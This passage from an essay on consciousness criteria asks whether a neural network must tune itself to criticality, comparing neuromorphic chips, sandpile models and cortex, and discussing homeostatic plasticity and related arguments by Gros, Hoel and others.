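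The best-known checklist for consciousness in artificial systems, published by Butlin, Long and colleagues in 2023, uses computational indicators drawn from several theories. The 14 indicators include recurrent processing, a global workspace, monitoring of one's own perceptions, agency and embodiment, but not criticality. The recurrent networks on BrainScaleS-2 might satisfy the indicator for recurrence, but they would satisfy it just as well far from the critical point. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the approach assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. On that assumption, the chip and the software would again be assessed the same way.

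The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a co-author of *From cacophony to hierarchy*, rejects this assumption in his own work. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. A critical chip might be slightly more brain-like than a non-critical one, but it would be no more alive. Cultured neurons are alive, but their avalanches don't help keep them alive, because the laboratory supplies their nutrients and controls their temperature.

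## Whether a system must tune itself

A criterion for consciousness based on criticality could require only that a system be critical, or also that it reach the critical point by its own dynamics. The stricter version would exclude a network that is critical because an engineer chose its connection strengths. But engineers also choose the rules and hyperparameters of networks that adjust themselves, so it isn't obvious how much of the tuning these networks do themselves.

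### Who turns the dial

Hernandez-Urbina and Herrmann answered this charge for a plasticity rule of their own, which Kinouchi and colleagues describe in their review. When a neuron fires, its outgoing synapses change by

ΔW = (1/τ)·e^(−φ/B) − u·e^(−Δt/D)

Here φ is the fraction of the neuron's targets that fire in the next step, and Δt is the time since its previous spike. The synapses tend to strengthen if the neuron's spikes have little effect and to weaken if it fires often. The network ends up close to criticality, but someone has to choose τ, B, u and D.

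Hernandez-Urbina and Herrmann reply that a system self-organizes if "nobody turns that knob but the system itself", where the knob is the control parameter. They admit that they tuned the rule, but the coupling strength still determines the network's phase, and the neurons' own activity now changes that strength.

The difference between tuning a system and letting it tune itself is more than verbal because the hyperparameters usually need less precision than the coupling. In the homeostatic network of Zierenberg and colleagues, m = 1 − h/r*, where h is the input and r* is the target rate, so an input of 1 per cent of the target rate gives m = 0.99. Doubling or halving that ratio changes m to 0.98 or 0.995. Doubling or halving the coupling in a network without plasticity changes m from 0.99 to 1.98 or 0.495. Kinouchi and colleagues conclude that the models they reviewed need only coarse tuning.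 They compare this to body temperature, which the body regulates even though the regulation presumably has hyperparameters too.

Coarse tuning is enough only if the network is allowed to stay slightly off the critical point. Reaching m = 1 exactly would require an input of zero. Kinouchi and colleagues point out that even the sandpile is fine-tuned in this sense, because it needs exact conservation and infinitely slow driving. Suppose each toppling lost 1 per cent of its four grains, or 0.04 grains on average. Grains must leave as fast as they arrive, so each added grain could cause at most 25 topplings on average, however large the grid. Without the loss, that average grows with the grid. Setting the loss to exactly zero requires as much precision as setting synapses to exactly their critical strength.

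More plasticity could reduce the remaining tuning. Kinouchi and colleagues suggest adding slower rules that adjust the hyperparameters, as Peng and Beggs did, and expect each added level to make criticality more robust. However, a designer would still have to set the constants of the slowest rule.

Gros (2021), in *A devil's advocate view on 'self-organized' brain criticality*, would call most of these networks self-regulated instead of self-organized. In the sandpile, power laws follow from conservation and slow driving, and neither rule specifies a critical point. A rule that steers a network towards criticality gives back what the designer put in. His own example is flow control, in which each neuron adjusts its gain until, averaged over time,

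(recurrent input)² = R²·(output)²

The spectral radius R, the size of the synaptic matrix's largest eigenvalue, equals 1 at the critical point. Each neuron can help set this global quantity using only its own input and output, but the designer chooses the target value of R.

Gros also thinks the brain is near criticality because it regulates itself. If he is right, a criterion that required self-organization in the sandpile's sense would exclude human brains, so anyone who wants to require self-tuning has to count regulation as self-tuning too.

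### What each system contributes

The next table divides the work for five systems.

| System | What the designer set | What the system adjusted | What the environment supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandpile | Toppling rule, open edges | Height of the pile | Single grains, with a pause during avalanches |
| Levina-Herrmann-Geisel network | Resting strength, transmitter used per spike, recovery time | Transmitter stores, and so the coupling | Small random inputs between avalanches |
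| 32-neuron network on BrainScaleS-2 | Plasticity rule and its rates, number of external synapses | Synaptic weights | Random spikes |
| Nanoparticle film | Coverage close to the percolation threshold | Filaments across the gaps | Steady voltage |
| Rat visual cortex | No designer; evolution and development shaped the cells and their plasticity | Synapses and excitability | Signals from the eyes and other brain areas |

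In the first four systems, the experimenters also control what the last column lists, and this can matter more than the hyperparameters. For instance, the 32-neuron network tuned itself, but its external input determined how close to critical it became.

The cortex may have more control over its input than the chip does. After an eye was closed, the rats' networks returned to their earlier distance from criticality while it was still shut. Zeraati and colleagues suggest that the deprived area may have compensated by coupling more strongly to other brain areas. Kinouchi and colleagues describe a model of turtle visual cortex by Shew and co-workers, which matched the recordings well. In this model, the synapses that carry sensory input adapt along with those inside the cortex. The chip's external synapses adapt too, but only the experimenters could add or remove them. Anyone who requires a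 system to tune itself would have to specify how much control the system needs over its input, and no obvious threshold separates the cortex from the chip.

### Switching plasticity off

The switch-off test of Zeraati and colleagues freezes the synapses once the avalanche statistics have settled. It distinguishes a plasticity rule that has tuned a network from one that is part of the network's ongoing activity. A slow rule can pass because the synapses barely change during an avalanche, so the network already behaves as if its coupling were fixed.

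If the coupling in a network with short-term depression were frozen at a random moment, the network would almost certainly not look critical, because the coupling keeps swinging around its critical value. Suppose the coupling spends equal time at every value between 0.95 and 1.05 times the critical strength, and the network looks critical only when the coupling is within 0.1 per cent of that strength. Freezing would then leave the network looking critical 2 per cent of the time. In a larger network the margin might be 0.01 per cent, which lowers the chance to 0.2 per cent. The chance approaches zero as the network grows.

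Between these extremes, Zeraati and colleagues describe a continuum of rules that differ in how long the critical state lasts after the rule stops. They place the modular networks of Rubinov and colleagues on this continuum. By contrast, the growth model of Kalle Kossio and colleagues, the recurrent network of Del Papa and colleagues and the 32-neuron chip did not need continuing plasticity to produce their avalanche statistics.

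The test also narrows the question of whether a system must tune itself to be conscious. If a network needs its plasticity to produce critical avalanches, that plasticity is part of its present dynamics, and any criterion based on those dynamics already covers it. A separate self-tuning requirement matters only for networks that stay critical without their plasticity. For those networks, the requirement is about what they did earlier or could do later.

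### One plastic and one frozen network

Suppose the 32-neuron network has settled near its critical point, and an engineer copies its weights to a second chip. Assume the two chips have identical circuits and noise. Plasticity stays on in the first and off in the second, but the processor on the plastic chip updates the weights only about once per second. Until the next update, both networks have the same weights, receive the same input and fire the same spikes. If consciousness required self-tuning, only the plastic network could be conscious during that second, even though the neurons' activity would be the same in both.

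The networks would come apart after a disturbance. The formula r = h/(1 − m) gives a simplified picture of how. Let both networks start with an input of 0.02 Hz and m = 0.98, and let the plastic one have a target rate of 1 Hz:

| Disturbance | Frozen network | Plastic network, once it has settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | m = 0.98, 1 Hz | m = 0.98, 1 Hz |
| Synapses weaken by 5% | m = 0.931, 0.29 Hz | m = 0.98, 1 Hz |
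| Synapses strengthen by 5% | m = 1.029, activity grows until something else limits it | m = 0.98, 1 Hz |
| Input doubles | m = 0.98, 2 Hz | m = 0.96, 1 Hz |

The plastic network recovers from changes to its synapses. But when the input doubles, the plastic network moves away from the critical point, while the frozen network stays where it was.

### Robustness and continual change

Robustness to synaptic change is still the best practical argument for self-tuning, because learning constantly changes synapses. According to Kinouchi and colleagues, criticality disappeared when Hernandez-Urbina and Herrmann turned off their self-tuning rule and turned on STDP, but it persisted when both rules ran together.

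Brains also have to replace their proteins, which Gros says have a typical half-life of about 20 hours. Spines, the small outgrowths that carry many of a neuron's synapses, can last two to three weeks in the adult hippocampus and longer in the cortex. A synapse can outlast its proteins only because the cell keeps rebuilding it. A brain that could not correct its synapses would probably drift away from the critical point. If consciousness requires criticality, a brain therefore needs regulation to stay conscious for long.

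This explains how a brain stays critical, but it doesn't mean that consciousness requires regulation at any given moment. A network tuned from outside could be just as critical as one that tunes itself, in the same way that a patient under a warming blanket can be as warm as someone who doesn't need one. A chip that stores its weights as digital numbers also needs less regulation.

Gros gives regulation a more basic role, arguing that a brain must keep its spontaneous activity steady to function at all, and that with varying input it can do this only near criticality. Better information processing would then be a side effect. The argument depends on the network generating much of its activity internally, since a strongly driven homeostatic network can hold a steady rate far from the critical point. Gros leaves open whether an artificial silicon brain would need to be near criticality or would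 only perform better there. If he is right about brains, a criterion based on criticality might track a by-product of regulation. But his argument gives no reason to think that regulation produces experience.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) gives another reason to treat the plastic and frozen networks differently. If a theory predicts consciousness from a system's inner workings, experimenters check the prediction against behaviour, such as verbal reports. But a lookup table could in principle reproduce the behaviour of a fixed network. Replacing the network with the table would then change the theory's prediction but not the evidence, which would falsify the theory. A theory based only on behaviour could never be wrong, which makes it trivial. Hoel argues that theories requiring continual learning escape both problems, and cites a proof that a static feedforward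 network cannot substitute for every plastic recurrent one.

Hoel uses the argument against large language models, which do not keep learning after release, and it would count against the frozen network for the same reason. It gives less support to the plastic network, because homeostatic plasticity returns a firing rate to a fixed target, and a network can do that without learning anything about the world. The argument also identifies testable theories of consciousness, and the true theory may not be among them.

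### History and design

The case against requiring a system to tune itself is clearest when two networks have the same frozen weights. If one chip reached its weights through plasticity and an engineer loaded the same weights into another from a file, both would then respond in the same way to every input and disturbance. Chandaria and colleagues assume that experience supervenes on a system's organisation, meaning that two systems with the same organisation cannot differ in experience. On that assumption, how a chip got its weights cannot matter by itself.

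The same reasoning doesn't settle the comparison between the plastic and frozen chips, because the plastic chip has an extra working mechanism and so is organised differently even while that mechanism is idle. Someone who wants to require self-tuning would do better to require that a system can tune itself now than that it has a particular history.

If a system had to set its own hyperparameters to count as self-organized, brains would have trouble qualifying too. A rat did not choose its neurons' target rates or its synapses' recovery times any more than a chip did. Engineers may aim for criticality, as Stepp and colleagues did when they kept only the settings that passed their tests, whereas evolution has no aims. But the engineer's intention makes no difference to how the finished chip works, and natural selection could also have favoured animals whose cortex stayed near the critical point.

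### Regulating activity and staying alive

Some theories tie the mind to life, and they might seem to favour self-tuning networks. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the enactivist view that consciousness can arise only in living things, which create and maintain their own parts (autopoiesis). *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly associates consciousness with systems that organize themselves, have a metabolism or a functional equivalent, and act on motives from their own internal states. A self-tuning network also organizes itself and uses feedback to keep something constant.

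A chip with homeostatic synapses regulates its activity but does not maintain its own existence. It doesn't obtain its own power, repair its transistors or build new ones. If the synapses stop working, the firing rate drifts but the circuits remain intact. An engineer can leave the chip switched off for a year, reload its weights and run it again. An organism's structure, by contrast, begins to decay as soon as its metabolism stops, as *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) points out. The paper argues from idealism, the view that mind is more fundamental than matter, but one can accept this contrast without being an idealist.

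Chandaria and colleagues likewise list homeostatic regulation separately from existential precariousness, the need to act to keep existing. A thermostat regulates temperature but doesn't have to act to keep existing, and they use it to check that their method gives sensible results for a system that hardly anyone considers conscious.

Nanowire networks come slightly closer to self-maintenance, because a new filament can grow across a broken wire. But this repair uses silver already in the wires and an external voltage. In an animal, regulating neural activity is part of self-maintenance because it helps the brain work, the brain helps the animal find food, and food keeps the neurons alive. A chip's firing rate has no comparable connection to the chip's survival.

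Theories based on self-maintenance therefore give no reason to require self-tuning. They would exclude both the plastic chip and the frozen one, however close either is to the critical point. *From Maps to Metabolism* allows for artificial systems with a functional equivalent of metabolism, but such a system would have to keep itself in existence, which homeostatic synapses alone would not enable it to do.
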